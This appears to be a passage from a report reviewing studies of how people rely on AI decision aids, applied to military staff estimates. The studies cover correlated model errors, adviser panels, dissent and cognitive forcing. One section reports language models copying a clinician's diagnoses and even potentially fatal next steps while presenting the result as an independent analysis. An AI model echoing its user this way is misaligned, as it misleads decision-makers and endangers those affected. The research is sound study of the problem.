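Other measurements suggest that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much information as two independent votes.

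Repeated samples from one model are even less independent. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from versions of GPT-4.1. On very hard four-option science questions, at least 80% of the full model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, its majority answer was wrong only 36% of the time. In a smaller check, two Claude models also chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would explain.

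GPT-4.1 is several generations old, and Gorbett and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so today's systems should make fewer errors than these. But their remaining errors may not overlap less, since more accurate models made more similar errors.

Unlike a yes-or-no question, a question about a load limit in tons has many possible wrong answers. Two models that err independently will rarely give the same wrong figure, so a shared figure would normally be strong evidence. But if both models read the March survey, they will both report 60 tons, no matter how differently their developers trained them. For a staff estimate, giving the second model different files, such as the engineers' own records, may therefore be more useful than choosing a model from a different company.

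### Three advisers, five advisers and one dissenter

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. Participants answered before and after reading the advice.

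The advisers were decision trees, simple models that make a prediction using a series of yes-or-no tests. Each was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o turned the features that mattered most to each prediction into a short written reason, so participants read fluent explanations from advisers that were often wrong.

Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on income was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Three advisers made no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task.

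Some of the gain may come from better advice rather than better judgment. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. These trees learned from the same data, so their majority was probably less accurate than that, but participants could still gain by following the majority without weighing the reasons, as some said they did.

The next table covers the three-adviser panels, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

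| Task | Kept a right answer against wrong advice: all three agreed | One dissented | Switched to right advice: all three agreed | One dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also much less likely to give up a wrong one. In these cases, final accuracy on the income task was slightly higher when the advisers were unanimous (57%) than when one dissented (51%), and the other tasks showed no significant difference. Dissent therefore reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice, much like the warning banner in the worked example.

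That comparison is limited because dissent was not assigned at random. It arose wherever the trees differed, probably on the harder cases, so some of the hesitation may reflect the difficulty of the case rather than the dissent. People still improved on their first answers when one of three advisers dissented.

With five advisers, a four-to-one split also made people more accurate than they were before seeing the advice, but a three-to-two split did not. The three-to-two split also lowered their confidence on income and reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. A near-even split is also weaker evidence, so even a sensible person might be no more accurate after seeing it.

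In a separate test with 88 of the participants, the three advisers had names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. These features did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, which is consistent with the weak effects of human-like wording elsewhere. On the income task, though, people who felt more pressure from these advisers switched more often.

Participants had to read the advice one adviser at a time and identify the features each adviser had used before continuing. An officer glancing at three columns does not have to do this, and may notice only that two columns match. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that software can create an artificial majority, because copying an AI adviser is easy. Five copies of one model that all report 60 tons look like a panel of advisers, but provide almost no more evidence than one copy.

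### Second opinions on every case or on request

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people recruited online judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave a prediction for each review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw the judgment of another crowd worker.

Second opinions from other workers reduced overreliance on the AI but increased under-reliance. When those workers agreed with the AI about three-quarters of the time, people accepted wrong predictions about 12 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about 6 points more often. With 75 right and 25 wrong predictions in every 100, people would avoid about 3 errors and make 4 to 5 new ones. Measured accuracy did not change significantly.

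On these figures, a second opinion increases the number of correct decisions only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. The aid in the worked example is right on 80 drafts in 100, so a second opinion would lead to between 2 and 3 fewer correct decisions per 100 drafts, assuming people responded in the same way. It could still be worth having for the bridge, where accepting a wrong draft does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

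The second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI model. The label made no significant difference. The opinions labeled as AI were human judgments, so the experiment shows how people treat a second opinion they believe comes from a machine, not how well two real models complement each other. In two of the four versions, people made significantly fewer correct decisions than those who saw no second opinion.

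Lu and colleagues suggest that people used agreement as a rule of thumb for whether to trust the AI, without thinking much about the individual review. Completion times support this. The reviews ran to nearly 300 words each, almost 6,000 in total, yet the median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds, so most people can't have read them in full. Staff officers have more at stake, but a tired officer with a briefing in ten minutes may also count opinions instead of reading them.

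In the third experiment, 336 people judged the reviews, and most had a button that showed a second opinion. Only a little over a third of those with the button used it. Among the 31 who used it when the other workers usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the button. They did not reject correct advice significantly more often. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it comes from a small, self-selected group. Among everyone who had the button, whether or not they used it, underreliance rose and overreliance did not fall significantly.

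### When the photographs and the data disagree

A single system can show separately what it concludes from different kinds of evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 German-speaking adults who had bought or assessed used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from photographs, once from data such as age and mileage, and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate assessments.

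| | Combined verdict only | With separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Assessments disagreed** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw that model outputs agreed, they accepted more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing outputs disagree had almost no effect, although the researchers had expected this to be the useful part.

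The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore uninformative, and any extra trust in it was a mistake. This makes the experiment a good test of whether agreement alone persuades people, but a poor guide to the net effect in a real system. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree, so an officer would be justified in trusting their shared answers more. The experiment can't show whether people would trust shared answers by the right amount. It also can't show whether people would learn to use disagreement that did predict errors, because participants never found out which verdicts were right.

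Disagreement may also have been hard to interpret. The photograph-based assessment usually indicated that the price was reasonable, so a conflict may not have looked alarming. Some participants saw a written reason for each assessment, but each reason covered only that assessment's evidence and didn't explain why the two differed. The combined verdict also seemed to have already resolved the conflict.

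That last point may explain why disagreement lowered reliance in the film-review experiments but not here. The film reviewers saw a competing verdict, while the car buyers saw disagreement within a system that then reached a conclusion. If this explanation is right, when a decision aid merges two load limits into one recommended route, showing the conflict in smaller type below will do little to reduce reliance on the recommendation.

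### Arguments for the other side and contradictions within an answer

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested whether showing people an argument against a model's prediction reduces their overreliance on it. In the study, 178 people judged whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. A model gave a prediction for each review and was wrong on 8. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the words that supported it highlighted. A third group saw all of this plus a second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words highlighted. A fourth saw one model's evidence both for and against its prediction.

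People who saw the second model's case accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw a single explanation, with no significant change in accuracy. Reingold and colleagues take the lack of a significant fall in accuracy as a sign that the disagreement did not simply make people distrust the advice. But if accuracy stayed exactly the same while acceptance of the 8 wrong predictions fell by 15 points, acceptance of the 12 right ones must have fallen by 10 points. That may still be worthwhile where accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

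Showing one model's evidence for and against its own prediction worked less well than showing two models that took opposite sides. This is a reason for caution about having a single model list the arguments against its own draft, although the evidence in the experiment was highlighted words, which give much less of an argument than a language model can write. Mishra and colleagues credit the same work with finding that showing each model's reasons, rather than only that the models disagree, could increase overreliance. The hotel experiment had no version that showed only the disagreement, so it can't support that claim.

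The researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Every participant in the dissent group saw dissent on every review, so its presence could not indicate which predictions were wrong. A model instructed to argue the other side creates the same situation. Reingold and colleagues also showed how easily a designer can produce a dissenting model. For a given review, they trained a new model on a smaller set of reviews plus that review with the opposite label. This reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the new model was still about 84% accurate overall.

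An opposing argument is therefore useful when it points to something specific the officer can check. For example, "The March survey predates the autumn floods" gives the officer a question to ask the engineers. "Bridges may be weaker than they appear" applies to every bridge, and an officer who keeps reading objections like that will soon skip them all.

Contradictions that a model produces unprompted within an answer are a better sign of error than those it was asked to produce. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. One answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7%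 of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. Even so, about 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation undermined. They saw no flag, so software that pointed out the contradiction might considerably reduce that share. The method suits staff estimates, which repeat the same quantities in several places. If one paragraph says a full fuel truck weighs 35 tons and another says the bridge has a limit of 30 tons, the software can show the officer both sentences without consulting another model.

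Software can also search for contradictions by asking a model about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the software can detect the error without knowing the right answer. When both models in a pair had accepted the same false claim, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors on three datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The test misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. For example, a model with only the outdated March survey would accept that full fuel trucks can cross and reject that they can't, so the test would find no contradiction.

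### Showing outputs only when they conflict

Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, because visible agreement made people miss more errors and visible disagreement did no harm. This would also save screen space and reading time. They have not tested the idea, and their figures support it less strongly than they imply.

If the car interface had hidden the separate assessments whenever they agreed, people might have behaved like those who saw only the combined verdict. They would then have overridden 37.5% of the wrong verdicts on those cars instead of 25.0%, but accepted 70.8% of the right ones instead of 80.0%. With three right verdicts for every wrong one, they would have made about 4 fewer correct decisions in 100. On cars where the assessments disagreed, showing the conflict would have made no difference. A display that showed the assessments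 only when they conflicted would therefore have performed like one that never showed them, unless something else on the screen made people act on the conflict.

People may not behave that way for long. An officer who knows that the software reports conflicts will assume that the models agree on an unmarked load limit, and perhaps that somebody has checked it. The students who used marked passages to check a long answer drew a similar conclusion about unmarked text, and some stopped reading it carefully. Hiding the agreement would then bring back much of the false reassurance it was meant to remove.

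How far an officer can trust an unmarked answer depends on how correlated the models' errors are, which the officer can't see. For the two models that are each right 80% of the time, 4 of the 68 unmarked answers are wrong if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 of 84 are wrong, although the screen shows half as many conflicts. An officer who checks only the marked answers will find 16 of the first model's 20 errors if the errors are independent, but only 8 if they are correlated. A unit that judged the software by how few alerts it produced would therefore choose the pair that leaves more errors unmarked.

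Silence can also mean that no comparison took place. The second model may have been unreachable, or the software may have failed to match two claims that used different names for the same bridge. In a headquarters with poor communications, this could happen often. The screen should therefore distinguish a claim that two models compared from one that the software never checked, and it should name the evidence behind an agreement:

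> **Bridge load limit:** 60 tons. Two models agree. Both used the engineers' March survey.

The last sentence matters most because it shows the officer that the agreement adds no evidence beyond the survey. If the second model had searched the engineers' files and found a later survey with the same figure, the line would list both surveys and the officer could reasonably move on.

When drafts conflict, the display should prompt the officer to check the facts rather than choose the more convincing draft. It could show the two sources, mark which is newer, and offer to send the question to the engineers. For a forecast, it could show which observation would decide between the drafts, such as whether a patrol finds the ten missing vehicles in the western woods.

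The participants in these experiments were all civilians who made simple either-or judgments about incomes, films, cars or hotels, and most could not look anything up or ask an expert. Officers who can telephone the engineers might make much better use of a disagreement between models. A trial for a command post would give staff officers estimates containing some errors that the models disagree about and some that they share. Counting the shared errors matters most, because a display that helps officers catch every error marked by a disagreement could still leave them worse off if they stop looking for the shared ones.

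## Requiring a judgment before the advice is shown

The officer can also supply the second answer. Before opening the machine's estimate, an intelligence officer writes down what the enemy battalion will probably do. The officer can then compare the two, and any difference is a reason to look at the evidence again. This judgment-first design is one kind of cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user reason before going on.

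### From checklists to decision aids

The pilot's checklist is an early, related safeguard. US Army aviators adopted it after a Boeing prototype crashed on take-off in 1935 with its control surfaces still locked. Such checklists mainly prevent people from forgetting a step. Medicine adapted the idea to a different error, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis too early and stops considering others.

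In 2003 the physician Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" for clinical decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, list the usual forms as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to rule out an alternative explicitly. They contrast these steps with courses that teach doctors about bias in advance, and cite studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnostic accuracy more. By that distinction, software that withholds a machine draft until the officer has written an answer is a forcing function, while a briefing that warns officers about errors in such drafts is education.

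### How judging first works

The experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba followed the standard sequence, in which people stated their confidence on a seven-point scale both before and after the advice. Applied to the northern crossing, it would run as follows:

1. The software shows the drone report, the radio log and the map, but not the draft.
2. The officer writes that the battalion will probably leave a rearguard at the crossing, and is 60% confident.
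3. The software shows the draft, which predicts that the crossing will be undefended by nightfall.
4. The officer keeps or revises the answer and gives a new confidence level.

Recording an officer's confidence shows the draft's influence even when their answer stays the same. An officer who still expects a rearguard, but whose confidence has dropped from 60% to 40%, has moved a long way towards the draft.

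The second step is meant to keep the officer from anchoring on the draft's conclusion. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, after reading the seller's description, again after reading either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and again after reading the other. The AI summaries had more influence when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

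The ratings had no right answers, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. Everyone had already rated the product from its description, which suggests that an early judgment based on little evidence doesn't remove the effect of whatever comes next. An officer should therefore see the reports, not just the question, before committing to an answer.

Judging first can also backfire, because the officer may anchor on their own answer. Someone who has written "rearguard" may read the draft looking for faults. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. That is sensible when their judgment is right, but otherwise it leads them to reject advice that would correct the mistake and accept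 advice that repeats it.

However, giving an answer first doesn't always make people stick to it. Tsuchiya and Baba had all their participants judge someone's income before seeing any advice, and participants usually gave up a correct answer when all three advisers disagreed with it.

### What the 2021 experiment found

Buçinca and colleagues provide the evidence most often cited for forcing functions. Their results come from 199 Americans, recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions, because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the picture.

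One group had no AI. Two groups saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in one case with a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The other three groups used forcing designs:

- **Judgment first:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
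- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The reduction also applies only to choosing which ingredient to remove. For the complete answer, including the replacement, people followed the wrong suggestion 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

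Overall accuracy did not improve either, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient on roughly 67% of questions with a forcing design and 72% when they saw the suggestion at once. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, 80 of them right, a loss of 5 percentage points on the right drafts cancels a gain of 19 points on the wrong ones. If 95 of the drafts are right, forcing leads to about four fewer correct decisions.

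The experiment provides little evidence about judging first in particular, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly and Buçinca and colleagues report their results together. A 30-second wait may therefore work as well as a written answer. If the people who judged first ended near the 27% average, many of them must have abandoned a right answer, since people working alone answered 49% of the same questions correctly.

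People found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust, preference and difficulty could be due to chance. These ratings are less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests when it states that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. One researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to tolerate added steps more readily than consumers.

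Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a higher and a lower half. In the higher half, forcing reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant change. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard.

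That conclusion rests largely on which results were statistically significant in each half. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient rose significantly in both halves, by 21 points in the higher half and 17 points in the lower half. The halves differed more on the complete answer, where only the higher half improved significantly. These results are weak evidence for giving different officers different software.

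### Why forcing failed in psychiatric emergencies

*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition on Biased AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested three forcing interventions on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), the interventions did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites other work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

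One likely reason is that some errors are easier to find than others. In the meal pictures, the ingredient the AI missed was on the plate, so anyone who looked again could find it. A biased estimate of violence risk may seem reasonable for each patient, and thinking harder about one case would not reveal the bias, which appears only when somebody compares many patients. People may also give up a first answer about a stranger's future behaviour easily, because it is uncertain.

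The form of the advice may matter more than its timing. In an earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the system flagged a feature of the case without making a recommendation.

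A staff could face the same kind of error if a model consistently underestimated how long defenders hold their ground. Each estimate would look plausible, and an officer who judged one crossing before seeing the model's estimate would not discover the pattern. To find it, the staff would have to compare many past estimates with what happened. In the meantime, the 2022 experiment suggests that a draft reporting "radio traffic fell by half after 0600" would distort judgment less than one that recommends crossing at dusk.

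### Clinicians who answered before and after a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders directly. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases in an hour, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In one arm, 27 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites, pasted their answers into the software with the case, and then revised them. The software could also produce a table showing where the doctor and the model agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

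The doctors' unaided first answers scored 75% on average. With the model's help, doctors who answered first reached 82% and those who saw its analysis first reached 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

This result counts against judging first, but the trial's conditions favoured showing the advice first. The model alone averaged 87%, better than the unaided doctors, so anything that made doctors defer to it was likely to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice and did not report how often doctors followed wrong advice. The trial therefore shows which order helps doctors more when the advice is usually good, but not which is safer when it is wrong.

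Doctors who judged first may have done worse on next steps because they defended their answers, though some evidence suggests they were not simply stubborn. Of the 43 doctors, 14 asked the model nothing further after its analysis, yet all 14 changed something in their answers. After the model's advice, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Another explanation is that the model had less to add because it copied the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the model's list of possible diagnoses included all three of a doctor's. It did so in 3% of cases when the model had not seen the doctor's answer and in 48% when it had. The system had been instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's, as Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) note in *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's preprint.

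### Keeping the first answer from the model

Newer models copy the user's input less, but most still do it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran 61 published hospital cases through 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analysed the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps. The instructions for the second analysis still told the model to do its own analysis.

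When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The models also repeated some of the clinician's next steps that expert raters judged potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Good input raised the models' scores, partly because they repeated the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list.

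An officer who expects a withdrawal and types that into the chat window may therefore get the same view back, reworded as an independent assessment. The match would look like confirmation, even though only one analysis had taken place. The software should store the officer's answer where the model can't read it, and compare the two only after the model has finished its draft. It also has to exclude the officer's notes from the planning files that the model searches.

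Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to bad input. This held in the three models they tried it on, including GPT-5. It is a useful fallback in ordinary chat, where officers will mention their own views anyway.

Other recent experiments suggest that extra effort is not valuable in itself. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They saw suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations, which were meant to make people work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. In their own trial of 150 people, a warning during a chat made users follow manipulative advice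 less often, but requiring a written reply to the warning brought no clear further benefit.

### What to commit to when the output is a long draft

Most of these experiments asked participants to choose from a short list. A course-of-action draft may run to several pages, and an officer who had to write their own version first would have no use for the software. Before seeing the draft, the officer needs to commit to a judgment only on the few points that determine the decision.

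The doctors' answer form is a good model. Doctors had to list three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and three next steps. On a military version, staff would list possible enemy actions, the reports for and against each, the most likely action, and what to find out next. Having to list evidence against their own answer may also make it easier for people to abandon that answer, though the trial did not test this separately.

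Suppose a brigade must decide whether to use the northern river crossing at dusk, use it after a patrol has searched the western woods, or cross farther south. The operations officer fills in three lines before the aid's draft appears.

| The officer commits to | The officer's entry | The machine's draft | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy's likeliest action | A rearguard stays at the crossing (60%) | The crossing will be undefended by nightfall | Which reports support a full withdrawal |
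| The deciding assumption | The ten missing vehicles can still reach the crossing | The ten vehicles have left | Whether anybody saw them leave |
| A ranking of the courses | 1. Cross after the patrol 2. Cross at dusk 3. Cross farther south | 1. Cross at dusk 2. Cross after the patrol 3. Cross farther south | Whether waiting costs more than the risk to the bridging engineers |

The deciding assumption is probably the most useful of the three. The software can prompt for it with the question, "What would have to be false for you to choose a different course?" The answer identifies something a patrol can check and the officer can look for in a long draft. A percentage for the enemy's action lets the officer change their mind partially, which a bare choice does not. The ranking shows at once whether the officer and the draft disagree about the plan, but it is also the entry an officer is most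 likely to defend, especially if the commander has seen it.

Designers can reduce that pressure by keeping an officer's first answer private until the officer has revised it. They should also ask for the same explanation whether the officer keeps or changes the answer. Officers will tend to keep their first answer if the software requires a reason only for changing it, and to accept the draft if the software requires a reason only for rejecting it. These are inferences from how people defend answers, not results from trials.

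Requiring a judgment first doesn't suit questions that the user can only guess at. A logistics officer who has to guess a bridge's load limit may write 50 tons and then be reassured that the draft's figure of 60 is close. The form should accept "don't know" and ask which person or document would have the answer. An officer who has written "the engineers' latest survey" has a reason to notice that the draft cites an older one from March.

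If the officer and the draft rely on the same reports, their agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. But an officer who reached that conclusion before seeing the draft may feel more confident in it when the draft agrees.

The form's effect on how officers read the rest of a long draft is also uncertain. They may go straight to the passages that match their three entries and skip the fuel annex, where the bridge appears. The West Point experiment can't show whether judging first helps, because every cadet judged first. A better test would use drafts with errors planted both in the points the form covers and elsewhere. One group of officers would get the draft immediately. Before seeing the draft, a second group would only read the reports, and a third would read the reports and fill in the form. If the second group caught as many errors as the third, the benefit would come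 from reading the reports, and designers could drop the form.

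## Questions that must be answered before a draft is accepted

An officer who has already read the draft can no longer judge the matter independently, but software can still make the officer reason before accepting it. It can lock the "accept" button until the officer names an assumption behind the plan, says what would happen if one step failed, or argues for a different plan. It can also highlight doubtful passages to show the officer where to look, without blocking acceptance.

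Naming an assumption lets somebody check what the draft takes for granted. A what-if question shows how much depends on a step, and so whether it is worth checking. Arguing the opposite makes the officer look for evidence the draft left out. Highlighting doubtful passages saves reading time, but only if the software can find them.

### Assumptions and what-if questions in five writing tasks

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared assumptions questions with what-if questions. They recruited 214 people online in the UK and the US to review machine-written work for five tasks: a library notice, an analysis of app reviews, a persuasive essay, tidied council minutes and a news summary. For each task, people saw the source material, a plan listing the AI's steps, and a draft that followed the plan. The longest draft had 651 words, which is much closer to the length of a staff paper than to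 the one-line advice in most experiments.

The researchers planted an error in three of the plans. The plan for the app reviews had an incorrect step, the one for the minutes left out an essential step, and the one for the news summary included irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft. People rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted people as over-reliant if their feedback accepted flawed work, and as under-reliant if it rejected sound work.

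- **Assumptions:** 45 people chose at least one step and said what the AI had assumed there, either by picking from a list or by writing their own answer.
- **What-if:** 50 people chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both:** 59 people answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.
- **No questions:** 60 people clicked "Proceed".

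Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. That difference was statistically significant, and the published effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But after correction for multiple comparisons, neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. Under-reliance was also lowest in the assumptions group, though none of those differences was significant.

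According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the direct comparisons show only that they worked better than the what-if questions, which may have done some harm.

A second analysis could support the abstract, but its published results are confusing. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a mixed model to account for each person doing five tasks, and adjusted for the task and people's thinking styles and experience with AI. The outcome was accuracy, or whether people correctly judged that an error was present or absent.

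| Group | Rank for accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy published for the mixed model | Accuracy if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The mixed model reverses the order of the groups by unadjusted accuracy, although the paper calls the two sets of results consistent. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, where their unadjusted accuracy was lower. Most likely, the researchers coded wrong judgments as 1 and right ones as 0, then described the results as accuracy.

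If so, the odds of a wrong judgment were less than half as high with assumptions questions as with none (odds ratio 0.45). The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.002 for this difference in one place and a corrected value of 0.33 in another. The odds ratio and its margin of error imply a corrected value of about 0.01, so the 0.33 may belong to a different pair of groups. The assumptions questions may have helped after all, but a buyer should see the corrected analysis before relying on that result.

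Dropout may also have affected the result. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at about the same size, but the assumptions group finished with 15 fewer people than the group with no questions. If the people who left were the least careful, the questions would look more effective than they were. But the group that answered both sets of questions lost hardly anyone, so the burden of the questions probably doesn't explain the dropout.

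### Effort and preference

The questions did not make the tasks feel significantly harder overall. People found the assumptions questions less mentally demanding than the two sets together, but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions. The paper's conclusion that the what-if questions imposed a higher workload therefore goes beyond its results.

The abstract also says that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the more effective assumptions questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. People rated the combination highest, though it did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each kind, six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions. A unit that chose by popularity might well pick the combination, and its officers would answer twice as many questions for no proven benefit.

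The interviews suggest how questions about a plan's assumptions can help. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. The question led this person to recheck one step of the plan, which turned out to assume access to information missing from the source material. People answering what-if questions often checked whether the plan sounded logical instead of working out the effects of a change. One said that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

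The participants were civilians whose only stake was a possible bonus for good feedback. The bonus, and the errors in three of the five tasks, probably made everyone look harder for faults than a busy officer would. Officers may also be less likely to follow wrong advice to begin with, since the cadets Kahn and colleagues tested did so less often than the public.

### Wrong text added to right answers

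*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tested three forcing steps on 34 employees of a large company. Each person answered eight questions from colleagues on topics such as leave and travel, using a company document of about 550 words and a suggested answer from a language model. Four of the suggestions were plausible but wrong. Each person used one of the steps on half of the questions and no step on the rest.

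- **Formulate:** people wrote their own answer before seeing the suggestion.
- **Read first:** people read the document before seeing the question and the suggestion.
- **Highlight:** the software coloured the sentences in the document that most resembled the suggestion.

Of the three, only highlighting works on a draft that is already on screen. The other two belong with the designs that make people think before they see the advice.

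None of the steps significantly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. On a quality score based on six yes-or-no questions, answers averaged 5.77 when the suggestion was right and 4.34 when it was wrong. The steps had limited room to help, because people used some of the suggested text in only 13% of tasks when it was wrong, compared with 92% when it was right. With about 11 people per step, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

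*Who Does What?* cites this experiment as evidence that forcing functions may make automation bias worse, but its results don't show that. The closest result is that people in the formulate group seemed to rely more on the AI in the tasks where they didn't have to write their own answer first. They used its text in 61% of those tasks, compared with 42% in the highlight group, but this difference could be due to chance. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were making up for the earlier effort.

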